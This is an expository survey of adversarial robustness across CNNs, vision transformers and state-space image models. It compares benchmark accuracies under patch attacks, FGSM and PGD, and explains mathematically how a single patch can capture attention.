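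On CIFAR-10 the ranking is reversed. With a budget of 8/255, the best RobustBench entry is a Wide ResNet with 73.7%, and the best transformer, an XCiT, ranks 43rd with 57.6%. This does not show that CNNs are safer on small images, because the training method also affects the score. In the same table, adversarially trained versions of one design, Wide ResNet-28-10, range from 54.9% to 67.7%. The CNNs near the top have had years of refinement, and many were trained with extra or artificially generated images.

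### How one patch can capture attention

AutoAttack treats every classifier alike. An attack designed for transformers can target attention itself. For each square of the image, an attention layer computes a query *q*, a key *k* and a value *v*. Square *i* gives square *j* the weight

$$a_{ij}=\frac{e^{q_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt d}}{\sum_m e^{q_i\cdot k_m/\sqrt d}},$$

where *d* is the length of the vectors, and its output is the sum of all values multiplied by these weights. The weights for each query add up to 1, so a square can gain weight only at the expense of the others.

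Suppose an image has 196 squares and every exponent is 0, so that each square receives 0.5% of the weight. An attacker changes one square so that its exponent becomes *s*. Its share is then

$$\frac{e^s}{e^s+195},$$

which is 43% for *s* = 5 and 99% for *s* = 10. If many queries point in similar directions, a key in that direction has a high score with all of them. The attacked square then dominates the output at every position within a single layer. A convolution has fixed weights, so an altered pixel cannot make a kernel ignore its neighbours, and in one 3×3 layer it affects at most nine positions. A real transformer has some protection, because it has several attention heads per layer and its skip connections carry the original features forward.

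*Give Me Your Attention* (Lovisotto, Finnie and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated this failure in DETR, an object detector that applies attention to features from a CNN. The patch moved one key towards the cluster of queries. The queries then attended to the patch, and DETR missed the remaining objects. Saha and colleagues had caused similar errors away from the patch in a purely convolutional detector, where the patch's influence had to spread through the receptive fields.

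Which architecture resists patches better depends on the attack. Bai and colleagues attacked ResNet-50 and DeiT-S, neither of them adversarially trained, with four textured patches covering at most 10% of the image. DeiT-S kept 47.7% accuracy and ResNet-50 only 19.7%, but the gap came from training. DeiT-S had been trained with CutMix, which pastes part of one training picture into another. When ResNet-50 was also trained with CutMix, it kept 49.1%, and adding a second kind of augmentation raised that to 52.4%. Against ten patches, this ResNet-50 kept 34.5%, 5.6 points more than DeiT-S.

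Unlike these patches, *Patch-Fool* (2022) was designed to exploit attention. It concentrates the attack on individual input squares and uses the attention weights to guide it. ViTs were consistently more vulnerable than CNNs to the full attack. In milder versions, which was more vulnerable depended on how many pixels in each square the attacker could change and by how much. Earlier studies had found ViTs more robust against small changes spread over the whole picture.

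Patches of equal area can also give an attacker different amounts of control. A 16×16 patch aligned with a ViT's grid covers one whole input square, while the same patch shifted by eight pixels in both directions covers a quarter of each of four squares. ResNet-50 has no such grid at its input, although its strides make it sensitive to position in other ways. A fair test would let the attacker choose the most damaging location for each model. Masking defences such as PatchCleanser avoid this problem for both kinds of network.

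### State-space and hybrid models

State-space models are a third way to connect distant parts of an image. They read the image squares in sequence and update a hidden state *h* at each step:

$$h_t=A\,h_{t-1}+B\,x_t,\qquad y_t=C\,h_t.$$

With fixed matrices, this is itself a convolution. For instance, if *A* = ½ and *B* = *C* = 1, the output is the current input plus half the previous one, a quarter of the one before that, and so on. The kernel is therefore as long as the sequence. Mamba, the best-known design, makes the update depend on the input, so the model can keep some information longer. VMamba applies it to images by scanning them in four directions, and MambaVision combines it with attention.

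*Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Visual State Space Models* (Malik, Shamshad and colleagues, 2024) tested versions of these models that had not been adversarially trained. The table gives their accuracy under white-box FGSM with a budget of 8/255.

| Family | Tiny | Small | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt | 36.4% | 49.1% | 51.3% |
| ViT | 2.3% | 11.0% | 24.2% |
| Swin | 28.9% | 48.0% | 54.8% |
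| VMamba | 42.9% | 48.4% | 51.2% |
| MambaVision | 46.2% | 53.4% | 52.7% |

Against FGSM, the state-space models did best at the tiny size, but Swin beat both at the base size. The tiny ViT is a poor comparison because it has only about a fifth as many parameters as the other tiny models. Twenty steps of PGD reduced nearly all the models' accuracy to about zero, so the FGSM results show how well one large step works against each model but are weak evidence about safety.

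Malik and colleagues also divided images into a 16×16 grid and removed 90% of the squares at random. The tiny Swin kept 47.2% accuracy, VMamba 34.8%, ConvNeXt 16.7%, ViT 7.9%, MambaVision 2.0% and ResNet-50 0.4%. Swin and ViT, both transformers, differed more from each other than VMamba did from ConvNeXt, so a model's family is a poor guide to how well it withstands even accidental damage.

The comparison after adversarial fine-tuning is more informative, but it included no CNN. On the ten-class ImageNette dataset, the tiny VMamba did slightly better than Swin and clearly better than the ViT. On CIFAR-10, which has much smaller images, the ViTs did better than the state-space models.

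More recent work has not settled the question. *RNN as Linear Transformer* (2025) compares attention, Mamba and a simplified form of attention after the same kind of pretraining. It finds Mamba competitive on unusual images, but those tests did not include adversarial attacks. In *Is Mamba Reliable for Medical Imaging?*, Latibari, Nazari and colleagues tested medical imaging Mamba models against FGSM, PGD and missing image squares, and they describe such models' robustness as underexplored.

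Papers also continue to claim that transformers have a general advantage. *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) ranks three transformers above the CNNs it tested in their use of robust features. However, one of the three, MaxViT, contains convolutions, and EfficientNet, a CNN, achieved comparable robustness. The ranking also does not control for training, so it cannot show that attention was responsible.

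### Differences that remain after matched training

With matched training, neither transformers nor newer convolutional networks are consistently more robust to small changes spread over the whole image. Swin is ahead of ConvNeXt by about a point, and ConvNeXt is ahead of the ViT by one or two, but changing the training recipe can shift any of their scores by more than that. The ViT kept its lead against L2 and L1 attacks in Singh and colleagues' large models, and that lead is big enough to matter when choosing a model. It is weaker evidence against convolution, because the small isotropic ConvNeXt had most of the same advantage.

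A single patch can capture a transformer's attention, whereas an ordinary convolution has no weights that an input can redirect. It is uncertain how much this difference matters after adversarial training. The 2022 experiments did not train both a modern CNN and a transformer against patches and then test each with attacks designed for it. Until someone runs that test, there is no good evidence that either architecture is safer against stickers.

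Differences in how the two kinds of network fail could still be useful. The survey *In Transformer We Trust?* describes combining a ViT with a large ResNet, on the grounds that a single perturbation is unlikely to mislead both. The combination made black-box attacks much harder when researchers first tried it. It would probably help less now, because newer transfer attacks such as OPS can mislead both kinds of network with a perturbation computed on a single CNN.
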